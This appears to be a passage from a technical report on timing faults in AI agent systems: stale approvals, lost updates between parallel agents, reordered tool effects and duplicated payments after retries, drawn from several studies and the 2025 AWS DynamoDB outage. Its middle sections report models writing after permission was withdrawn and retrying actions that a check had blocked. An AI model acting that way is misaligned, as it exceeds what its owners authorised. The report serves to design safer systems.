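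The fix also reacts to harmless changes. Jiang and colleagues expect needless pauses and alerts on pages where advertisements constantly refresh. Their 0% figure measures whether the agent avoided wrong actions, so a cancelled purchase counts as a success even though the user still has no ticket.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The best-documented recent failure of this type involved conventional automation rather than AI agents. It affected DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that many other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, two kinds of software kept those addresses current. A Planner regularly produced a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic.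 Three independent Enactors, in separate locations, each took the latest plan and applied it to a series of endpoints, the names that customers connect to.

The events of 19 October happened in this order:

1. One Enactor checked, once, that its plan was newer than the plan already in place. It then began to work through the endpoints.
2. It fell far behind, because it had to retry its update on several endpoints.
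3. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
4. A second Enactor took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
5. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
6. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, so nothing stopped it.
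7. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and every address disappeared from the endpoint's DNS record.

From 23:48 Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address got an empty result. The Enactors could not repair the record, so engineers had to repair it themselves. They identified the DNS fault by 00:38 and restored the records by 02:25, and customers could connect again by 02:40. Other services took until the following afternoon to recover, partly because AWS could not renew expired leases on its servers fast enough.

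Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explained the delay in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Only one Enactor at a time can update an endpoint, and the others wait and try again. Normally they all fail to get access about equally often, but this time one Enactor failed several times in a row, and the waits added up. Howard said the automation then got stuck because each update saves a pointer to the previous live plan, so that an operator can return to it, and the software could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed.

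Which guide word, on which step, would have exposed this? A team reviewing an Enactor's procedure might have written the following:

| Step | Guide word | Likely entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the plan to each endpoint | LATE, from the schedule | Addresses stay out of date a little longer, but two other Enactors do the same work | Nothing alarming |
| Apply the plan to each endpoint | MORE, applied to duration | One Enactor falls behind and the others carry on | The delay, but not its effect |
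| Apply the plan to each endpoint | LATE, since the freshness check | An old plan replaces a newer one | Event 6 |
| Delete old plans | AFTER, across two Enactors | The deletion comes after an old plan has gone live again | Event 7 |

The most useful entry is LATE on the update, measured from the freshness check, but it would not have been enough because an old plan looks harmless on its own. Howard said the engineers had considered a return to an earlier plan, which the next update would correct, but had never imagined one this old. The team would also have needed AFTER on the clean-up and to consider the two entries together, which is much easier to see in hindsight.

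A review of the design documents might have missed the fault even if the reviewers had asked the right questions, because the documents no longer matched the running system. When the engineers later built a mathematical model of the system, they found that the original design was correct but that the code had come to differ from it in small details.

In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says that every update began by checking that the Enactor still held its turn, and the whole update failed if it did not. The check and the update were atomic, but the check did not include the age of the plan.

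### Approval as a check

When a person approves a plan, they check it against current conditions, but the agent carries it out later, when those conditions may have changed. The delay grows if the reviewer spends an hour reading carefully or leaves the request open over lunch. More careful review should catch more bad plans, but it also allows more time for conditions to change so that a good plan no longer works.

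How much the delay matters depends on what the plan is about. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured this in simulations of five systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and an online marketplace. At each step, a controller proposed an action and a checker approved it if it met a fixed condition, so every approval was correct when given. Eight steps later, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions no longer met that condition. In a system that adjusts itself every quarter of a second, eight steps take two seconds.

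Longer delays did not always change more verdicts. In the marketplace, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and one other system, it was near 48% after one step and barely changed with longer delays. A faster reviewer would therefore help in the marketplace but make little difference in the sensor network. A human reviewer may take minutes or hours, which is far longer than any of these delays.

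Approvals have also gone stale in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, which are public notices of faults that the vendor has since fixed, from three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action:

- A user approved a script, and somebody rewrote it before it ran.
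- A user approved a command, and a changed search path made the same name run a different program.
- A user approved a working directory, and a link then pointed to another one.
- A user approved a configuration entry, and somebody later edited the command in it.
- An approved action waited in a queue, and ran although the operator had tightened the policy in the meantime.

The third case resembles the Unix flaw of 1996. In the other 12 advisories, the approval never covered what the product did, for example because the approval window left out part of the command. Nothing changed after the approval, so a faster approval would not have helped. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are across products.

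Agent frameworks differ in what they check after a person approves a call. Santos-Grueiro examined the versions current in October 2026 and found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit both run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the outside world. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up the decision when the call runs and ties it to that call and its exact arguments. This prevents an approval from being applied to a changed request, but it doesn't protect against changes in the outside world after the approval.

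One experiment ran five models in LangChain on five ticket-handling tasks each, and was designed to change the ticket or the permission while a request waited for approval. The change happened in 23 of the 25 runs. Those runs had 28 writes waiting, and LangChain carried out all 28, although none still had valid permission. A more capable model would not have helped, because LangChain did not call the model between the change and the write.

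In one case, an approval went out of date without any outside interference. Each model put two changes to the same ticket into one message, and the approver accepted both for version 7 of the ticket. The first change produced version 8, so under the rules of the experiment the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain applied the second change anyway, with all five models. This matters in practice if the second change would no longer make sense to the approver after seeing the first. A reviewer can look for this pattern in any plan that asks for several approvals at once.

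Models are less likely to act on an outdated approval if they are told about the change before they act. In a separate study, Santos-Grueiro gave agents tasks in which an owner withdrew permission or changed a relevant fact partway through. The instructions told them to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid permission in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. The count for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 26 to 15. In 12 of those 15 runs, it had sent the final write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

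### Approvals that expire

An expiry time is an obvious safeguard, because an approval without one may stay valid indefinitely. In the version of LangGraph that Santos-Grueiro tested, an approval given during a pause did not expire and could not be withdrawn.

A fixed deadline is easy to understand, but it treats all approvals alike. Shraga and colleagues compared it with an expiry time that depends on the state of the system. Their method takes the distance between the current reading and the limit, and divides it by the average size of recent changes:

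steps until expiry = (distance from the limit) / (recent change per step)

Suppose the sensor network is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets. It is losing 6% now, and this figure has recently moved by about one percentage point per step. The approval lasts (10 − 6) / 1 = 4 steps. If the action would take effect after eight steps, the software rejects it and uses a fallback. If the figure had moved by a quarter of a point per step, the approval would last 16 steps and the action could go ahead, unless a separate upper limit applied.

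At a delay of eight steps, this rule cut the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8% across the five systems. In the sensor network, the only system where the researchers also measured performance, the average score was −960, the same as with no expiry rule. A fixed deadline also rejected approvals that were still good, which lowered the score to −1,200. The rule is an estimate and can fail if the reading suddenly jumps. It also needs a numeric reading with a limit, which many agent tasks lack. For example, somebody can rewrite a script without any reading first approaching a limit.

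For such tasks, Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use approval that names the exact change, the version of the record it applies to and an expiry time. The receiving service uses up the approval in the same atomic operation as the write. If the approval lasts for time t, and no clock is wrong by more than e, the write happens at most t + 2e after the approval is issued. The owner cannot revoke the approval during that period, so a longer lifetime means it stays usable for longer after the owner changes their mind.

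If an approval's lifetime is too short, it expires before the worker can use it. In a test with 16 parallel workers on one desktop computer, almost none finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, because a typical worker took 342 milliseconds to use its approval. With a lifetime of one second, nearly 99% finished as long as each worked on a different record. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, even with a lifetime of ten seconds. The first write changed the record's version and invalidated the other 15 approvals, so those workers needed new ones.

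### Testing the conditions again

An approval's age is only a proxy for whether the facts behind it still hold. The outside software can recheck those facts at the moment of the write. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty is deciding which facts to recheck. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. A failed second validation and a new entry in the snapshot's audit log would both change the record's version number, but only the failed validation should stop publication.

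Zheng and colleagues compared three rules on a real database, with 16 kinds of operation such as restarting a job or granting a role. They forced a change into the gap before each write. Some changes made the action unsafe and others were harmless. All three rules stopped every unsafe action that the listed conditions covered, but they differed a great deal in what else they stopped:

| Rule at the moment of the write | Actions blocked after a harmless change | All attempts that ended safely with the task done |
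|---|---|---|
| Nothing anywhere has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| This record has the same version | 80% | 38.1% |
| The listed conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The third rule works best if the list is complete. The researchers also tested five dangers missing from the list, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The third rule let all five through. The version rule caught the three that altered the record itself, but missed the two that happened elsewhere, such as a new job that had started to depend on a file the agent was about to delete. The version rule is cruder, but it gives some protection against dangers the team has not thought of.

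If the team wrote down what each action relies on during a timing review, it can use those entries as the list of conditions to test. When an action is hard to undo and the team is unsure of its list, it may be worth using the version rule despite the extra refusals.

The check also has to be part of the write. When the agent's software checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step, a change forced between the two steps made 45.5% of all attempts unsafe, the same share as with no check. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check were unsafe. Under one of those random loads, 66.0% of attempts with no check were unsafe. A separate check just before the write therefore protects well against chance changes, but poorly against an attacker who can time a change to fall between the check and the write.

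Permissions are especially hard to handle because they are often stored in a different system from the data. When the software checked permission in one service and then wrote to another, 9.1% of attempts in the forced test were unsafe, because the owner could withdraw permission in between. The single-use ticket reduces this problem by carrying the permission to the service that does the write, but it can't reflect a withdrawal made after the ticket is issued.

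The software that served the reading, not the model, should supply the version number for the comparison. Some small models copied the number wrongly, and the wrong number sometimes matched the new version, which let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. There were none when the software kept the number itself.

An agent also has to respond sensibly when an action is refused. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and looked at what the models did next. When the refusal message contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried the same unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When the message contained the failed condition and the current value, they did so after 1.6%.

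### What happens when a paused plan resumes

Another question for a reviewer is where the agent's software resumes after an approval pause. It can continue at the approved call, or restart from an earlier point and repeat the steps in between.

If a paused run resumes at the approved call, it keeps everything the agent read before the pause. A reviewer should then measure LATE from when the agent read the data rather than from the approval, because the readings may be hours older. LangChain's approval feature has this problem because it runs the approved call on resuming without rereading the data.

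If the software repeats earlier steps after a pause for approval, the agent gets fresh readings, but it may also repeat earlier actions, such as sending an e-mail. The fresh readings can lead it to request something different from what the person approved. A framework that ties each approval to the exact arguments, as OpenAI's does, should detect the difference. LangChain matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, so if repeated steps produced the same calls in a different order, it could apply an approval to the wrong call.

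Whether an agent repeats earlier steps or rechecks its data after a pause for approval may depend on the framework, its version and where the pause sits in the code, so the team should test its own set-up. It can add a step before the pause that writes one line to a log, have somebody edit the record the plan depends on while the plan is waiting, and then approve the plan. Two lines in the log mean that earlier steps ran again. If the agent still acts on the record's old value, nothing checked the record after the pause.

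## Parallel agents reading and writing the same data

When several agents work on the same data, one agent's change can destroy or undermine another's work. The simplest case is the lost update. In an example from Yang and colleagues, agent A makes one function in a file faster while agent B fixes a bug in another function in the same file. Both start from the same version, and each saves the whole file when it finishes. If A saves first, B's save brings back the slow function, and neither agent gets an error message.

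If n agents all read the same version before any of them saves, and each save replaces the whole item, only the last save survives. The share of work lost is (n − 1)/n, which rises with the number of agents. Khan observed this on Letta, a server that gives agents a lasting memory and lets several of them share one block of text. In each of six rounds, four agents read a shared plan and added their next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared, as the formula predicts. Letta's documentation warns about simultaneous edits and advises giving each agent its own section. In an earlier experiment, reported in *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one entry at the same time, and they silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

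For each save in a plan, a reviewer can ask whether the save replaces the whole item or only the agent's own part, and who else could have changed the item since the agent read it.

Even when every agent's changes are kept, the result can contradict itself. The S-Bus experiments included 180 runs in which agents wrote a shared text. When the software kept every contribution, a language model acting as judge found contradictions in all the final texts. When later saves overwrote earlier ones, it found them in 85.6%, because overwriting had removed some of the contradictions along with the work. The reviewer should therefore also ask whether the agents' changes will make sense together.

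### Lost updates in released software

LangGraph is a widely used framework in which developers build an agent application as a graph of steps that share named fields. By default, LangGraph stops with an error if two parallel steps write to the same field in the same round, but a write in a later round silently replaces the earlier value. Developers can prevent this by giving the field a reducer, which is a function that combines the old and new values, for instance by appending new items to a list.

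Khan searched GitHub for the two messages that LangGraph prints when it stops in this way. Bug reports or proposed changes in 34 projects outside LangGraph's own organisation mentioned at least one of them. The search could not find silent overwrites, because they print no message. The count is also only a rough guide to real conflicts, because one report describes the error appearing when a parallel branch updates a different field.

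A public bug report filed in May 2026 describes one silent loss in deer-flow, an open-source agent application from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. A to-do list is visible while the agent works but vanishes when the run ends. According to the project's own test, a later step sends an update with an empty to-do field, and the default rule replaces the list with nothing. Khan reproduced this on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, where two to-do items disappeared without a reducer but survived with deer-flow's own.

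The repair caused a new problem. Another component had declared the same field with a different type, so the application would not run with both, and removing the reducer brought the original bug back. Both reports were still open in June 2026. The components have to agree on one rule for the field, which is harder than fixing either one alone.

The deer-flow case is good evidence that agent software loses data silently, but weaker evidence about timing hazards. The later step always runs after the list has been filled, so the loss doesn't depend on which of two agents is faster. A reviewer would be more likely to find the loss with the guide word AS WELL AS, by asking what the step sends in addition to its own result, than with AFTER.

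### Names for timing faults

Database researchers call such faults anomalies. In a dirty read, for example, a program reads another program's unfinished change, which may then be cancelled. In a phantom read, a program repeats a search and finds records that were not there the first time. Databases offer several isolation levels, each of which rules out certain anomalies. "Read committed" rules out dirty reads, and "serializable" is much stricter. Stronger levels usually slow the database down, so developers choose the weakest one that is safe for their application. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents editing the same code may need the serializable level, whereas agents in a debate, each writing its own arguments, may need only a much weaker one.

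Khan applies the same method to agents and describes five anomalies. Each resembles a known database fault, and Khan claims no new theory of concurrency. But three features of agents do not fit the usual database assumptions:

- **Long generation.** Database theory assumes that a program can protect the data it has read, with a lock or a fixed snapshot, until it finishes. An agent's long generation phase breaks this assumption.
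- **Changing tools.** The set of tools an agent can call is itself something that others can change. Database theory has no equivalent.
- **Irreversible effects.** A database recovers from a failed transaction by undoing its changes. Some of an agent's actions have no such remedy.

The table gives a short timeline for each anomaly, with a question that applies BEFORE or AFTER across agents.

| Anomaly | Timeline | Question for the reviewer |
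|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | A reads a value. B changes it. A acts on the old value. | What if B's change comes after A reads but before A acts? |
| Phantom tool | A chooses a tool. Somebody removes or changes it. A calls it. | What if the tools change after A has read the list? |
| Causal cascade | A writes a plan. B acts on it. A supervisor withdraws the plan, but B's result stays. | What if somebody withdraws this output after others have used it? |
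| Tool-effect reordering | One agent requests effect 1 and then effect 2. Effect 2 happens. Effect 1 happens. | What if a later request takes effect before an earlier one? |
| Split view | A change reaches the main copy of a record. A reads that copy. B reads another copy without the change. | What if an agent reads before the change has reached every copy? |

### Stale generation

A stale generation occurs when agent A reads an item, agent B writes a different value to it, and A then writes something. In symbols:

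A's read time < B's write time < A's write time, and the value A read ≠ the value B wrote

A may write to a different item from B. In that case nobody's work disappears, but A's result may rest on outdated information.

The *S-Bus* paper gives an example based on a real bug in Django, a web framework. Several agents share a description of the database. Two of them read version 3, which specifies the database system PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to specify SQLite, for testing. The first two finish a migration script and a set of tests, both for PostgreSQL. No error appears, although both are for the wrong database.

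Giving each agent a consistent snapshot when it starts does not prevent this. In the example, both agents read the correct description, and it became wrong only later. Preventing a stale generation requires that the values an agent read still hold when it writes.

Khan measured how often stale generations occurred in three small workflows, with 100 sessions of each and GPT-4o as the model:

| Workflow | How the agents share data | Sessions with a stale generation |
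|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | A planner writes a plan, and an executor then reads it | 1% |
| Triage | A reporter writes a ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer resolves it | 35% |
| Edit and review | An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changes it | 100% |

Khan warns that both endpoints were engineered. The editing workflow's rules made a stale generation unavoidable, and the planning workflow's strict sequence left almost no opportunity for one. Only the triage result depended much on what the model did, because the overlap varied with the order in which each agent made its calls. The rates were stable when Khan repeated the experiment, at 0%, 33% and 100%, but they mostly reflect the design of each workflow and are weak evidence of how often agents in general fail.

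The rates also include harmless cases, because the definition of a stale generation only requires the old and current values to differ. To count the cases that mattered, Khan reran agents with the current value in place of the old one and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100, because the editor was writing a definition that did not depend on what it had read. So only 43 of the 143 stale generations in the editing workflow, or 30%, affected a decision.

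In all of those cases, the agent had read an entry that was still empty. A separate test replaced one real value with another, and the agent changed the ticket's priority in 150 of 200 cases. It usually did so when the two values fell on different sides of a boundary between priorities. A reviewer can therefore check whether knowing the new version of each shared value would change what the agent does. If it wouldn't, the team can move on to the next value.

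### Tools that change and plans that somebody withdraws

In the simplest form of the phantom tool, somebody removes a tool while an agent is preparing to call it. The call will probably fail with an error, which the agent can see and respond to. Khan also counts a tool as a phantom if its inputs have changed, and this can be more dangerous. Suppose a tool originally archived old records, but after an update it deletes them unless the caller sets a new option. A call based on the old description still runs, but it now deletes the records.

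Khan has shown phantom tools only in scripted tests, so there is no evidence of how often they occur. None of the three research systems Khan compared keeps the set of tools stable while an agent works. A team's list of everyone who can change the shared state should include whoever installs and updates the tools.

In a causal cascade, a second agent's result stays in place even though someone has withdrawn the work it was based on. Unlike in a stale generation, the withdrawal can come after the second agent has finished. In that case, a check at the time of writing would have passed because the plan was still valid. If a third agent has built on the second agent's result, that work has to be reconsidered too.

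Khan tested this with a planner that wrote a one-line plan for an ambiguous ticket, an executor that acted on it, and a supervisor that then decided whether to withdraw the plan. Each of three models ran 200 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 never withdrew a plan, GPT-4o mini withdrew 15.5% of them, and Llama 3.2 withdrew 44.5%. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, the executor's result stayed in place unless the software removed it. That was inevitable, because the executor had always read the plan. The difference between supervisors is more useful to know, because it shows that the same workflow can have no cascades with one model and many with another.

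A correction can cause the same trouble as a withdrawal. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent announces a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third has already started on the original. The correction is in the message history, so a later reader may assume everyone followed it. For any output that other agents use, the team should ask who has already acted on it and how they would learn of a change.

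### Effects in the wrong order

Tool-effect reordering, in which changes take effect in a different order from the one the agent requested, can occur with only one agent. Khan found this in ToolNode, the LangGraph component that carries out a model's tool calls. When a model puts several calls into one message, ToolNode starts them all at once, and each takes effect when it finishes.

For the test, Khan gave the models five tools for launching a database, which were meant to create it, set up its structure, load reference data, build a search index, and turn on live traffic. The instructions described the task and did not ask for parallel calls. ToolNode and the models' calls were real, but the tools were stand-ins that only waited for a set time.

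| Model | Turns tested | Turns with several calls in one message | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst cases, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. GPT-4o mini had requested the steps in the right order, but the quickest step finished before the others. When all the tools took the same amount of time, the effects always occurred in the right order.

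Longer batches are more likely to finish in the wrong order. If the finishing order is random, two calls finish in the intended order half the time, and five calls only once in 120. In Khan's test, the order was wrong in 4 of 12 batches of two calls and in all 18 batches of five. These rates depend on the delays Khan chose, so they do not predict how often a real application would fail. The test does show that ToolNode does not enforce the order of calls in one message. A user of LangGraph's JavaScript version had already asked for a way to run such calls one at a time.

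The conversation record does not show the fault. In all 33 turns with several calls, ToolNode returned the results in request order, even when the effects had happened in a different order. A person checking the record would see the database created first and the traffic turned on last.

When Khan replayed the same 33 batches one call at a time, every effect occurred in the right order. Without such a safeguard, the outcome depends on whether the model sends its calls together. A plan that has worked for months could start to fail when somebody switches to another model, even if the plan is unchanged. A reviewer should therefore apply BEFORE to the calls within a single message, and not assume they will take effect in the order written.

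### Different copies of the same record

Large services often keep several copies of their data. A change reaches the main copy first and the others a moment later. Two agents have a split view when they read the same record from different copies and get different values. Suppose a hotel sells its last room. One agent reads the main copy and tells a customer that the hotel is full, while another reads a copy that doesn't yet show the sale and offers the room to somebody else.

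Khan treats this anomaly separately because the model behind the other four assumes a single data store. Khan has not measured it with real agents. If every agent reads from the main copy, two agents that read the same version of a record will always see the same value. They can still get different values if the record changes between their reads, but then the later value is newer.

Agents can also see different versions of the same data without a large database. Two subagents that start at different times may receive different snapshots of the code. Messages can also go out of date. Yang and colleagues describe Minecraft agents that act on a message about the game world after another agent has changed that part of it. The reviewer needs to know which copy each agent reads and how out of date it may be.

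### How common these faults are

None of these experiments gives a rate for deployed systems. Khan notes that measuring one would require large-scale recording of what working agents read and write. The available evidence comes from test workflows, collections of failed runs and bug reports, and the figures vary greatly.

Khan ran six workflows, modelled on public examples for LangGraph and another framework, AutoGen, 100 times each. In five of them, the agents shared no changeable data, and none of the 500 sessions had stale generations. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and stale generations occurred in 90 of 100 sessions, the highest figure for a workflow that Khan did not design to fail. At least some of these look harmless. In one session, the planner reworded a task from planning and executing it to continuing to execute it, and this counted as a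 stale generation because the executor had read the earlier wording.

The lowest figure comes from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems with a public collection of 1,242 recorded runs. Khan converted 600 of the runs into a form that software could check and found no stale generations. The 600 were the runs that Khan's software could read. If they had been a random sample, the true rate would very probably be below 0.61%. Few of them contained an agent that read shared data and wrote afterwards, so the result reflects how those systems share data more than how safe it is to share it.

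MAST's categories do not settle the matter, since Yang and colleagues attribute "inter-agent misalignment" to timing and Khan does not. Khan's earlier *S-Bus* paper cites the creators of MAST for a finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in LangGraph. This is hard to reconcile with Khan's later work, which found no MAST category that corresponds directly to the anomalies. The public collection also covers seven frameworks, and LangGraph is not one of them, so it is best not to rely on the 23–31% figure.

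Yang and colleagues also point to a benchmark in which 37.2% of failures came from agents submitting an answer too early and 29.9% from agents failing to agree. They classify both as concurrency problems. An early answer could be a timing fault, if the agent did not wait for information from another, or poor judgement, if it already had everything it needed, and the label alone is not enough to tell which.

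Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents scored 63.3% when each had its own copy of the files and 55.5% when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they had separate copies. The difference of about eight percentage points between the two multi-agent setups suggests that interference hurt performance. However, the setup with separate copies also checked the work when merging it, which may account for part of the gain.

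The newest field data come from bug reports. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned several agents working together. Three of their categories could contain the faults described here:

- **Concurrency**, such as events from parallel agents getting mixed up.
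- **State inconsistency**, where agents see different versions of the same data. This category has 36 reports.
- **State loss**, such as parallel updates that are missing from the final result.

The other two categories can have no more reports than the largest category of their kind, which is 40 for concurrency and 36 for state loss. The three therefore cover at most 112 of the 944 reports, or 12%. The true share of timing faults is probably lower, since an agent can also fail to see data because of an ordinary programming error. Problems handing tasks from one agent to another were more common than any of the three, with 62 reports.

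Bug reports are biased in the other direction, because people report what they notice. A crash is obvious, but a lost addition to a shared plan may look as if an agent forgot it. The reports also all predate 16 November 2025. Lyu and colleagues list several products that now run agents in parallel, including one that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job.

Low rates may partly reflect precautions. According to Lyu and colleagues, current systems run one agent at a time, divide the data so that no two agents write to the same part, or give each agent a copy and merge the copies at the end. Khan found that LangGraph and Letta give the model fresh data each time it generates, which leaves little chance of generating from stale data. Refreshing the data this way does not protect an agent that relies on an old tool result, as agent A did with its list of services in the Kubernetes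 run.

How a plan's agents share data is a better guide to its risk than any of these percentages. Khan examined 16 common ways of organising agents and found that six allow one agent to read a field while another changes it. In tests with three models, each of those six produced a stale generation in all 20 runs when the agents worked in parallel. The other ten, which keep the agents' data separate, combine their changes or make the agents take turns, produced none.

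## Calls that run too long, finish late or happen twice

A step that starts on time, in the right order and with current facts can still do damage if it is TOO LONG or TOO SHORT. The consequences depend on whether the step is a call, a wait, a loop or a lock (which lets only its holder change an item).

| | TOO LONG | TOO SHORT |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The agent gives up, but the service may still finish the work | The service replies "accepted", and the agent treats the work as done |
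| Wait | The facts the agent read beforehand go out of date | The agent looks before the result is visible and repeats the action |
| Held lock | Other agents queue behind the holder | The lock expires while its holder is still working, and a second agent starts changing the same item |
| Loop | The agent spends time and money without finishing | The agent stops checking on a job that would have finished a minute later |

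A time limit guards against an operation running too long, but the limit can be too short. If a lock expires after 30 seconds and its holder takes 40 seconds to generate a change, two agents can end up editing the same item. When a call times out, the agent stops waiting, but the service may still be working on the request.

### A payment that happens twice

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $400 and allows 30 seconds for the call:

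1. The agent sends the payment request.
2. The service makes the payment.
3. The network loses the service's reply.
4. After 30 seconds, the agent's software reports a timeout.
5. The agent assumes the payment failed and sends the request again.
6. The service treats this as a new payment, and the supplier receives $800.

If the network had lost the request instead of the reply, the agent would have seen the same timeout, and resending the request would have been right. The request might also still be in a queue, in which case the service will make the payment later.

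An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an action, such as a payment. The key is a label that the agent's software creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt. The service stores the key with the outcome and returns that outcome if the same key arrives again.

A postcondition check helps the agent decide whether to retry. A postcondition is a statement that should be true once the action has worked, such as "the supplier's account shows a payment of $400 for invoice 311". After a timeout, the agent's software reads the account and retries only if the payment is missing. The check has to cover the whole intended effect. A check that only looks for an invoice record, for example, will pass a record with no amount.

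### Checking before trying again

In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested these two remedies together in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They built a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool call. When a call fails and it's unclear whether the action happened, the wrapper checks the postcondition. If the action hasn't happened, the wrapper retries once with the same key.

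The agent ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and had two tasks in a simulated environment. One was to activate a customer account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished writes and conflicts at three levels. The probability of a timeout, for instance, was 5%, 20% or 35%. The baseline agent retried immediately without checking. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

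| Task | Faults | Success, immediate retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
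| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

A success rate alone can hide repeated actions. In the invoice rows with many faults, the baseline succeeded in 96% of runs but repeated an action in 76%. By Mansoor and colleagues' own figures, the reduction in duplicates narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold in two of the six settings, although they describe it as significant in all of them.

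The baseline is weak because its instructions were to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The comparison therefore shows the harm of careless retrying, but not how often a model would retry carelessly without those instructions.

A separate run on the customer task compared the parts of the method. Immediate retry succeeded about 58% of the time, the full wrapper 72%, and a version that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time. The check accounted for most of the benefit, and the simulator could inject another fault on each retry.

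The wrapper calculates its key from the agent, the action, its details and the current time period. If the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next period, it will get a new key, and the service will treat the retry as a new action. If the period is too long, two identical payments that the user wants may share a key, and the service will make only one. It is safer to create one key for each intended action and keep it until the agent knows the outcome.

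### When checking cannot settle the matter

A much larger study, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), followed in September. It ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes in a simulator with six services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. A hidden ledger recorded every action that took effect. Li counted an action as duplicated even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who gets a refund for a second charge has still been charged twice.

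| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six stronger models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

These rates cover only episodes with an injected fault, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in normal use. They show that the stronger models handle the textbook case well, because they check before retrying. The instructions told the models to perform every action exactly once, and without that sentence the weaker models duplicated actions much more often.

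If an agent checks whether a request went through while it is still in transit, the agent finds nothing and sends the request again. Double delivery is worse, because the agent receives a normal success message and has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt prevents the duplicate.

Li proves that an agent cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once by checking whether it has happened, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose a request times out. Either the request was lost, or it is delayed and will take effect later. Until it does, every check gives the same answer in both cases. An agent that always completes its task must eventually resend a lost request, say after ten minutes. If the request is instead delayed by more than ten minutes, the agent will still resend it, and the action will happen twice.

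If such a limit exists, the agent can safely check once this much time has passed since it sent the request:

safe waiting time = longest time in transit + delay before a change becomes visible

In 123 episodes, agents waited at least a minute before retrying, and every episode produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the documented visibility delay, but they counted it from the error message. They should have counted it from when the original request took effect, which they could not know.

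When requests always took effect after 90 seconds, software that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got 99% of episodes right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that assumed a one-hour limit got only 84% right, and the average episode lasted 50 simulated minutes. When the software automatically attached a key to every write, it got 94% right and the average fell to 1.5 minutes.

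In a version of the simulator where every write accepted a key, agents supplied one in 98% of episodes with a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. After a delayed request, no retry with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent no key the first time or changed it for the retry, for instance by appending "-retry1".

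Agents duplicated 28–31% of the ordinary writes they could check, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they had no way to check, the stronger models usually asked a simulated human operator, whereas a misleading check gave them false confidence. The simulated operator always knew the truth, but a real one may not.

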